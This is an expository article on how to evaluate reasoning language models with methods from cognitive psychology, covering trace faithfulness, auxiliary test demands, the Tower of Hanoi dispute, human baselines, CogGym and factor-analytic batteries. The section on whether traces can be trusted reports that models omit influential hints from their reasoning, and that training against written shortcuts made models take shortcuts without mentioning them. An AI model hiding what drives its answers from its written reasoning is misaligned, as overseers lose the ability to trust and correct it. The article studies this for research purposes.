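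A simpler explanation is that harder problems take any solver more work. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several abilities, models of every family used more tokens on harder items, and the number grew roughly exponentially with difficulty. A program that factorizes numbers by trying every divisor also takes longer on large numbers, as a person does, but that doesn't show that it thinks like a person. The correlation shows that the same items tend to be demanding for people and models. To learn whether they take the same steps, researchers have to examine what the traces contain.

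### Whether traces can be trusted

The main objection to relying on a trace's content is that it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Psychologists have the same problem with people's explanations of their own choices. *Telling more than we can know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of the shoppers, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

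Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should have included it. The hint appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces in such cases and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. An evaluator who relied on the traces that omitted the hint would have missed the main cause of the answer.

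Training can make a model more likely to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that accidentally penalizing a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning reduced the shortcuts it discussed openly by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by De Varda and colleagues, set off much of the work on trace length. They answered one critic that traces don't have to be faithful for their length to reflect the effort of thinking. That is right, because a token count measures how much the model wrote, not whether it was true. But the argument supports only claims about effort, so it doesn't help a study like Kargupta and colleagues', which depends on the content of the steps.

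Another reply is that models need the trace to solve hard problems. In LeGris and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-120B solved 25% of the puzzles at low reasoning effort and 72% at high effort, so the extra text evidently helped it find the answer. A model can pick a hinted option without writing anything, so hints are a severe test of whether traces leave things out. They are weaker evidence about whether the steps in a long calculation are the ones the model relied on.

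An evaluator can test that by changing a step. In the cipher example, the trace for "gur png fnq" should include the step "q becomes d". The evaluator replaces this with "q becomes w" and lets the model continue from there. If the model now answers "the cat saw", the answer depended on the written step. If it still answers "the cat sad", it either got the letter from somewhere other than the written step or corrected the error, and the text after the change may show which. The experiment needs a model that will continue from an edited trace, which mostly rules out commercial models whose developers hide the raw traces.

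## Separating ability from test demands and comparing with people

An evaluator can edit a step in a reasoning trace to find out whether the answer depended on it. But a model may reason correctly and still fail because the test also requires something else, such as reading a picture or writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake. People fail tests for such reasons too, and psychologists have long had to separate a subject's ability from their performance on a particular test.

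### The toy under the cloth

The classic case concerns object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth, and concluded that they don't understand it is still there. As Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, many later researchers disagreed, because an infant who searches also has to keep the toy in mind and coordinate several movements to uncover and grasp it.

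In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and two colleagues tested whether infants expect a hidden object to still be there, without requiring them to search for it. They showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, then placed a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped against it, which suggests that they expected the box to be there. Longer looking can have other causes, so this easier test needed its own control conditions.

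Remembering the toy and pulling off the cloth are auxiliary demands, things that a test requires but that are not part of the ability under study. Suppose a subject applies the ability correctly on a share *a* of the items and meets the other demands on a share *d*. If the two are independent, the expected score is

*a* × *d*.

A score of 45% could then come from a strong ability and a demanding test (0.9 × 0.5) or from a weak ability and an easy test (0.5 × 0.9). Testing the model again on a version with fewer extra demands can distinguish these cases.

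### Two ways to test grammar

Hu and Frank compared such versions with language models. To find out whether a model knows that "The keys on the table are old" is grammatical and "The keys on the table is old" is not, an evaluator can ask it which sentence is better. The model then has to understand the question, compare two sentences and produce the right label. Alternatively, the evaluator can skip the question and calculate the probability that the model assigns to each sentence:

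log *P*(sentence) = Σᵢ log *p*(wordᵢ | earlier words).

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Small models did better on this measure than when answering the question, and the gap was widest for the smallest and least trained models. If an evaluator compares a small model with a large one only by asking questions, some of the apparent difference in grammatical ability may be a difference in the ability to answer questions.

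The probability measure gives a better idea of what a small model has learned about grammar, but someone who wants a model to correct essays needs one that can answer the question. Evaluators can also reduce a demand so far that they give away the answer, as Pi and colleagues nearly did when they told GPT-4 that Anna recognized what was in the container. Evaluators can check for this by giving the easier version to a program that lacks the ability, such as one that only looks up similar questions. If its score rises too, the change did more than remove an unrelated difficulty.

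In Beger and colleagues' ConceptARC experiment, the models sometimes produced the right grid using unintended rules, so accuracy overstated their grasp of the concepts. When the models received images instead of digits, accuracy understated it, because they sometimes stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong, for example by misjudging its dimensions.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about auxiliary demands began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules, and concluded that the models' reasoning collapses on larger puzzles. Newspapers soon reported this conclusion.

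In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The minimum number of moves therefore satisfies

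*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1, which gives *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

In the Tower of Hanoi, moving three disks from peg A to peg C takes seven moves: small to C, middle to B, small to B, large to C, small to A, middle to C and small to C. Moving eight disks takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves.

Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point their reasoning traces also became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt gave them the algorithm to carry out. The models did even worse on a river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every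 time but failed a crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general reasoning abilities beyond a certain complexity. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Marcus saw the results as support for his view that such models can't reason reliably beyond what resembles their training data. Willison was less impressed. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he wrote that the study looked to him like a more thorough version of the usual trick questions, with puzzles so large that models run out of output tokens.

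Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, developed this objection in a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, and the models could produce at most 64,000 tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so the models could not write out a full answer beyond 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen's corrected version acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models chose to stop early, as one did when it wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

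Three findings count against this as the main explanation:

- Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. A model that is only saving space would stop or abbreviate, not make an illegal move.
- *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut short, yet models still failed.
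- Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks.

Lawsen's objection to the river crossings was stronger. With *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people, a solution exists only if

*k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1.

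With a three-seat boat, at most five pairs can cross. The original study included larger groups and marked the models wrong for failing to solve these impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the crossings with six or more pairs, along with the towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that their conclusion still held because most of the models had already failed with three pairs.

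When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-seat boat, so the failure at three pairs was not common to all reasoning models. It also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That takes 197 trips, but they follow a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is over. The model struggled most with five pairs and three seats, where few sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, as Lawsen also argued.

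Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the method, but they may not have worked it out themselves, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools on similar grounds, comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand.

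### Small errors in long answers

A model that knows the method can still fail through an occasional mistake, because one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. If it makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *M* moves with probability *p*ᴹ. But this formula doesn't fit the results well. If errors occurred at a constant rate and the first typically came around move 40, Claude would have failed roughly half of the 31-move puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them.

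Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that errors build up. A network computes each token from everything written so far, with slight inaccuracies. As long as these stay below a threshold, the network still picks the right token, so they do no harm. In a longer text the inaccuracies grow, and once they cross the threshold the model writes something wrong. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, and in one simple case it reduces to

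accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* reflects how noisy the model is. The table compares this with independent errors, using invented values chosen so that both give 14% at eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 62% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 38% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% | 14% |
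| 9 | 511 | 2% | 4% |

The last column looks like the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found, although the imagined model uses the correct method at every size.

To test the formula, Raju and Netrapalli gave three reasoning models eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied a simple rule: write the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the predicted curve. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. It did fit when the prompt imposed one method.

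A good fit doesn't prove that the errors arise this way, but it weakens the common inference that a model that fails suddenly is only matching patterns. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops, often of more than 50%. The paper assumed that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually and that only shallow pattern matching would fail abruptly. But the last column of the table shows that a system that applies the right algorithm with slight noise can also fail abruptly.

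Part of Shojaee and colleagues' case therefore holds. The reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred dependent steps in text, even when given the algorithm, and output limits don't explain this. The critics also didn't explain why the traces became shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed. But the results don't show that the models had no general method, and the larger river crossings can't be used as evidence.

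The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call reasoning. Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a sequence of valid steps from start to goal, so they would count every slip as a failure of reasoning. Here it means drawing a conclusion that the information supports, so a solver who knows what to do at each step but makes one mistake in 255 moves has reasoned well and executed badly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) supports the distinction. It describes a system that split the 20-disk puzzle into small steps for language models and completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The models could evidently do the individual steps, and the difficulty was in staying accurate over so many of them.

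Tools make an even larger difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that leading models answered 88% of its deep problems correctly when they could run code and 1% when they couldn't. The score with code is relevant to someone who wants the problems solved, but a researcher studying how many steps a model can track in text needs the score without it.

### Two scores on the same games

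The same issue affects ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The model was the same both times, so the 30-point difference must come from the set-up or from chance. The OpenAI set-up that Willison described for the model's predecessor keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Without this, a model may have to work out again what it has already discovered about the game. If the set-up for GPT-6.2 Astra also kept the model's reasoning and gave no hints about the games, the 100% score is the better evidence that the model can discover unfamiliar rules. It is also the fairer score to compare with people's, since people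 remember their earlier reasoning as they play.

The 70.3% is better for comparing models from different companies, because each model works under the same conditions. But a common set-up can suit one model's training more than another's, so a lower score doesn't always mean a weaker ability. Customers can't use either number to predict the performance they will get unless their own software handles the model's reasoning in the same way.

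To find out what caused the difference, an evaluator could add only the carried-over reasoning to the standard set-up. If the score rose to nearly 100%, the lack of memory between requests had caused the lower score. If the score hardly changed, something else in the adapted set-up was helping, and the evaluator would have to check whether it was legitimate help or a clue to the solution.

### Collecting a human baseline

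A human baseline consists of the scores of a described sample of people tested on the same items and under the same conditions as the models. None of the Tower of Hanoi studies above compared the models with people who had to write out 255 moves without a board. Many people who understand the puzzle would probably make at least one mistake, and a human baseline would help show how many.

The evaluator first decides which people the claim is about. "Better than people" could mean better than the average adult, than university students, or than the best of several people who tried an item. These standards can give very different results. At least two people solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, but the average participant failed a large share of the tasks. The report should give the sample's age, education, country and experience with similar tests, and the spread of the scores.

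People and models need comparable tools as well as the same instructions and practice. If the model can write a long trace, people should have paper, and if it can run code, people should be able to use a computer. Giving people disks to move would change the task, because they could see the current position at any time, while the model would have to work it out from its own text. Showing the model the updated position after every move would make the comparison fair.

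Comparisons with people should also account for motivation. A model can run at its highest reasoning effort for hours, while a participant paid a flat fee earns more per hour by finishing quickly. Short sessions, enough time and a bonus for correct answers bring people closer to their best performance. Researchers who recruit online should also guard against participants pasting the questions into a chatbot.

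Some participants won't try, and the rule for excluding them can decide the result. Suppose 80 of 100 people take a four-option test seriously and get 80% right, while 20 click at random and get 25%. The average is 69% with everyone included and 80% without the random clickers, so a model that scores 75% beats the human average only if the random clickers are included. The evaluator should fix the exclusion rule before seeing the results and base it on separate attention checks, because excluding people for low scores on the test itself would automatically raise the human average.

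Studies need a rule for excluding answers from models as well as from people. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only the answers that followed the requested format. This makes sense if following a format is not part of the ability being tested, but studies should report the number of excluded answers next to the accuracy, for both models and people.

### CogGym

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest attempt so far to match conditions for people and models. It collects 258 experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 published papers. The experiments use text, images or videos and cover tasks such as judging blame, guessing what someone wants and predicting how objects will move.

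Each experiment goes through these steps:

1. An AI agent converts the original materials into a standard file containing the instructions, items, response options and human data.
2. A researcher compares the result with the original experiment and sends it back for correction until the two match. This takes about an hour on average.
3. The same file produces both a web page for human participants and a prompt for models.
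4. Each model answers every item ten times.

Wu and colleagues tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. For each experiment they correlated a model's average answers with people's average answers and squared the result to get *R*². To see how high *R*² could reasonably go, they also split the human participants into random halves and correlated the halves with each other. Half a sample gives noisier averages than a full one, so they corrected the correlation *r* with the Spearman–Brown formula,

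*r*(full) = 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

If the halves correlate at 0.80, for example, the estimate for the full sample is 0.89.

| Type of experiment | Best model's *R*² | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Videos | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people better. Among downloadable models, newer ones didn't consistently match people better once the analysis accounted for size. The match with people also improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, but its results varied widely even between experiments from the same paper, so the topic alone is a poor guide to how closely a model will match people.

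Bad conversions or unreliable human data could also have caused the low fit, so Wu and colleagues reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with a mean *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the model, 0.84 is probably a more realistic target than the 0.93 in the table, because the participants were new and took the converted version. The gap between the model and people is smaller on this comparison, but still clear.

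Models might also have learned the published results in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at recognizing the studies, gave the exact title for 29 of 175 from the materials alone. Its match to the human data was not significantly related to how close it came to the right title.

*R*² also has a weakness, because it measures only how closely two sets of numbers fit a straight line. If people rate the blame in three stories at 20, 50 and 80, a model that answers 60, 70 and 80 gets a perfect *R*² of 1, and so does one that answers 80, 50 and 20, the reverse of the human judgement. Wu and colleagues also compared the full distributions of answers, which would reveal both faults. On this measure, where 0 is a perfect match, the best models scored 0.10 on text and 0.25 on videos, while two halves of the human sample scored 0.05 and 0.07 against each other. Since a model gives nearly the same answer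 every time, Wu and colleagues had to ask it to estimate how people's answers would be distributed, so the measure partly tests a model's knowledge of people instead of how much its own answers vary.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Even a carefully matched test may not measure in a model what it measures in people. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told Heaven that psychological tests for people rely on many assumptions that may not hold for language models. One is that people who do well on a test will also do well on a similar one. The programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved all ten coding problems posted before 2021 but none of ten posted afterwards, a gap that a person would not normally show.

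Psychometricians have a precise form of this worry. A test measures the same ability *θ* in two groups only if members with equal ability have an equal chance of answering each item correctly:

*P*(right | *θ*, person) = *P*(right | *θ*, model).

This condition fails when the model has memorized answers, which raises its score, or can't read a picture properly, which lowers it. Evaluators can't check the condition directly because they can't observe *θ*, but they can look for items that are unexpectedly easy or hard for one group, and check whether success on one test goes along with success on another. For example, GPT-3 beat university students on abstract analogies, but when Webb's team asked it how to move gumballs between bowls with a cardboard tube and other objects, it mostly proposed methods that made no mechanical sense. Webb said children can easily solve this problem.

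The objection is stronger against questionnaires than against experimental tasks, which Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*. A personality questionnaire asks people to report on themselves and assumes that their answers reflect stable traits. Nobody has established that language models have such traits. An experimental task assumes only that the system responds to its input in ways that an experimenter can measure and change.

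In one example task, models rate how similar two years are. Large models behaved as though they measured years from a reference point and compressed the more distant ones, which resembles how people perceive many quantities. If the reference point were 2025 and the compression logarithmic, 2015 and 2005 would seem as far apart as 1925 and 1825, since the distance from 2025 doubles in both cases. Researchers can detect this pattern without assuming that models experience time as people do.

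Some critics make the opposite complaint, that evaluators hold models to standards people don't meet. A model's mistake at move 40 of the Tower of Hanoi is called a collapse of reasoning by some researchers, though most of us call the same mistake a slip when a person makes it. Lawsen asks whether such evaluations can "distinguish reasoning from typing". The complaint is justified whenever a study has no human group or gives people easier conditions. It doesn't apply to the shuffled alphabets or the digit matrices with a moved gap, where people did the same problems and their scores held up.

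Both complaints can be right about the same study. A test can overstate a model's ability because the model has seen the questions, and also understate it by marking answers wrong for their format. The remedy is to test each suspected influence separately, because there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

### Being right and being human-like

A model can differ from people by performing better. On the new puzzles modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, people usually gave the tempting wrong answer, while ChatGPT-4 was nearly always right. A model that made the same mistakes as people would be more human-like but less accurate.

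Which model is better depends on its purpose. Someone who wants correct answers should score the model against the logic of the puzzle. A researcher who wants to predict how people will respond to a survey needs a model that reproduces their mistakes. A matching error rate is not enough to show that a model reasons as people do, because the model might get different puzzles wrong. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, argue that the field needs to look beyond human biases. Li and colleagues go further and call it a category error to demand that a model replicate human traits perfectly.

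Wu and colleagues considered whether the models' low fit in CogGym might mean that they reasoned better than people. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had published accuracy scores. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not significant. The better the model did relative to people, the more closely its answers matched theirs. Superior reasoning therefore probably does not explain the low fit in those 11 experiments, but they are too few to rule it out for the rest.

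Many of the other experiments ask questions without a correct answer, such as how much someone is to blame for an accident that several people helped cause. If people give the driver 70% of the blame and a model gives 40%, the model has failed to predict their judgement. To show that it reasoned badly, an evaluator would need other evidence, such as evidence that it overlooked a fact in the story or gave a different answer when only the driver's name changed.

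## Building a battery that yields an ability profile

CogGym measures how closely a model's answers match people's, but it doesn't show which abilities the model has. A single experiment can't show that either, as GPT-3's conflicting results on the Cognitive Reflection Test and the spaceship task illustrate.

Psychologists use a battery, a set of tests that covers several abilities with more than one test for each. The result is an ability profile, which gives a separate estimate for each ability instead of one overall score.

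### Choosing abilities and tasks

An evaluator builds a battery in roughly these steps:

1. Choose the abilities, from a theory of cognition or from the work the model will have to do.
2. Pick at least three tasks for each ability.
3. Vary the format, so that the tasks for one ability don't all use multiple choice, for example.
4. Give the battery to many models and check that tasks for the same ability agree with one another more than with the other tasks.
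5. Combine the tasks that pass this check into one estimate per ability, and report its uncertainty.

Any task score reflects both the ability and things peculiar to the task, such as its wording. Averaging several tasks dilutes the peculiarities. If the tasks for one ability correlate with one another at *r* on average, an average of *k* tasks has a reliability of

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from what the tasks have in common. With *r* = 0.4, reliability is 0.40 for one task, 0.73 for four and 0.87 for ten.

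The tasks may still have the wrong thing in common, such as their format. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models a text version of Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing cell of a 3 × 3 grid of patterns. With eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right and GPT-5 got 54%. When the models had to write the missing cell themselves, Claude fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. An evaluator who used only multiple choice would have judged the two models about equal. Claude ran without its reasoning mode, which may be why it did so much worse when it had to construct an answer.

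Even when the abilities come from a theory, the tests may not measure them separately. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues started from ACT-R, which explains human thinking as separate modules working together. They divided five capabilities into 16 operations, such as breaking down a goal, drawing an analogy and correcting an error. They reused existing datasets for six operations, adapted datasets for four and made new material for the other six. To test inductive reasoning, for example, they had the model propose up to 20 triples of numbers, told it whether each one fit a hidden rule, and then asked it to state the rule.

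All four of Cui and colleagues' tests of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, use the model's answers to the other tasks. Metacognition scores may therefore agree with scores on those tasks partly because the tests share material. Cui and colleagues call their dimensions orthogonal, or independent, but only the correlations between the dimensions' scores can show how independent they are.

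### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on many tasks correlate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is a list of one model's task scores, and *f* is a shorter list of its scores on the factors. *L* contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each task depends on each factor, and *e* is the part of each score specific to that task, including error.

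If there is only one factor and all the scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. Suppose many models take four tasks, with these invented correlations:

| | Syllogisms | Analogies | Word lists | Story recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Analogies | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Word lists | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.70 |
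| Story recall | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 1 |

The first three tasks are enough to find the loading of syllogisms:

√(0.72 × 0.63/0.56) = √0.81 = 0.9.

Dividing the other numbers in the first row by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for analogies, 0.7 for word lists and 0.6 for story recall. A single factor therefore predicts a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 between word lists and story recall. The actual correlation is 0.70, so these two tasks share something that the others lack, and the evaluator needs a second factor to account for it. Each ability should have at least three tasks, because two tasks give only one correlation, which can't determine two loadings.

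Real data are noisier, and software estimates all the loadings together. To decide how many factors to keep, analysts often use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than factors from random data of the same size. Analysts then have to name the factors. "Memory" would be a natural name for the second factor here, but if the two memory tasks were also the only ones with written answers, the factor might just reflect the answer format.

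Kearns uses the loadings to check convergent and discriminant validity. Two tests of mathematical reasoning should both load on the same factor, and a history quiz should load on it less.

### Scoring questions of different difficulty

An evaluator who simply counts right answers treats an easy question and a hard one alike. Item response theory estimates ability from which questions a model gets right. Desai and colleagues used its simplest formula, in which questions differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination *a*, which says how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones:

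*P*(right) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

As before, *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question. If a model has an ability of 1 and the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, the probability of a right answer is

1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.5)) = 1/(1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73.

A weaker model with an ability of 0 would have a 0.27 probability of answering correctly. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.56 for the stronger model and 0.44 for the weaker one, so an answer to this question would be much weaker evidence of which model is stronger.

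Kearns uses a version that allows for guessing. If a model with no ability would answer correctly with probability *c*, the overall probability of a correct answer is *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*. With four options, *c* is 0.25, so the 0.73 becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73 ≈ 0.80.

### Why factors depend on the models tested

Factor analysis works on the differences between test-takers, so it can't detect something they all have. Nearly everyone has two lungs, so the number of lungs hardly correlates with running speed, although nobody could run without them. Likewise, factors found across models describe how the models differ and need not correspond to components inside any one model.

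It follows that the factors can change when the evaluator adds or removes models. Suppose each task score is the sum of a part that depends on the model's size, with variance *V*, and an unrelated part for each task, with variance *U*. Any two tasks then correlate at

*V*/(*V* + *U*).

If the set runs from tiny models to huge ones, *V* might be four times *U*, which gives a correlation of 0.8 and a strong general factor. Among models of similar size, *V* might be only a quarter of *U*. The correlation would then be 0.2, and the general factor would largely disappear even though no model had changed.

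Kearns gives two further reasons to expect unstable factors. Companies may release only models that do well in their internal tests, so the available models aren't a fair sample. The population of models also changes much faster than the human population.

Earlier studies found different structures. Kearns reports that Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo found three factors across 29 models in 2023, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and tried to group the tasks by a standard theory of human abilities, but the grouping didn't fit the data. They settled on a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The two studies also used different benchmarks, so the difference in their results can't all be attributed to the models.

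Kearns tried to separate ability from size, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after removing the part that size could predict. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variation. Kearns then made two changes. The new method let size influence the factors, and it converted each score to

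log((score − chance)/(1 − score)).

This stretches differences near the top of the scale. If chance is zero, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. Three factors replaced the dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor stood in for model size. However, an analysis that used the converted scores but left out size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The conversion itself therefore seems to have broken up the factor, so the structure can depend on the scale of the scores as well as on the choice of models.

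As a further test, Kearns left out one task at a time and used the estimated abilities to predict how the best fifth of models would score on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant, but both had far smaller errors than size alone, so the scores evidently contain information about the models that their size does not.

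### A general factor and three clinical tests

People's scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor, *g*, explains this, and later theories place narrower abilities such as memory and abstract reasoning alongside or below it. Haznitrama and colleagues looked for a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

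So models have a general factor too, but it may have a different cause. The 156 models probably vary widely in size and training, which can produce a general factor as described above.

The researchers wanted tests of more specific abilities, so they built a benchmark called NeuroCognition from three tests that psychologists use on people, including patients:

- Raven's matrices test abstract reasoning.
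- The spatial working memory test has the participant search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes unnecessarily.
- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test has the participant work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changes without notice after five correct answers in a row, so the test measures cognitive flexibility.

The scoring penalizes wasted moves as well as failures. In the search task, the score is

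(tokens found/tokens required) × (1 − errors/valid guesses).

A participant who finds 6 of 8 tokens and makes 10 errors in 40 valid guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. On the card test, each completed rule earns 5/*g*, where *g* is the number of guesses it took to get five correct in a row.

People normally have to remember which boxes they have opened, but the models received the full history in the prompt. Haznitrama and colleagues accept that this removes the storage part of working memory and leaves the updating and use of information. Eleven people took the test both ways and averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with the history.

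The ten models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The best models matched or beat people on the text versions of all three tests but did worse with images. In the search task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 with a text description as well. The researchers conclude that people have trouble remembering, while models have trouble manipulating information they already have. But GPT-5 probably just had difficulty reading the picture, which is an auxiliary demand. The text added no information to the picture, so a model that was bad at manipulating information should have struggled in both conditions.

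In people, scores on Raven's matrices correlate strongly with general ability. Across these models, the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual reasoning. These estimates are too uncertain to establish that the test measures a separate ability. The 0.09 comes from ten models and has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.7, while the 0.87 comes from six models and has an interval from about 0.2 to 0.99. The other two tests didn't correlate significantly with the outside tests the researchers had matched to them, but those estimates are just as uncertain. We therefore can't tell from NeuroCognition whether the human division into abstract reasoning, working memory and flexibility also holds for models.

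### Testing human groupings on 54 models

A larger study, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), addressed that question directly by giving text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 publicly downloadable models from 23 families. The tasks covered working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. The study compared the models' answers on each task with published human data.

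Many of the models showed the same effects as people but made different errors. In the 2-back task, the participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Both people and models are more likely to say "match" wrongly when the letter appeared recently but not two places earlier. In the Stroop task, the participant names the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. In the text version, a label gives the colour. Both people and models do worse when the word spells a different colour from the one they must name.

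| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: wrongly says "match" to an ordinary letter | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Stroop: accuracy when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop: accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Knowledge questions: accuracy | 72.2% | 65.9% |
| Knowledge questions: average confidence | 79.3% | 85.9% |

A researcher who checked only the direction of these effects would have called the models human-like.

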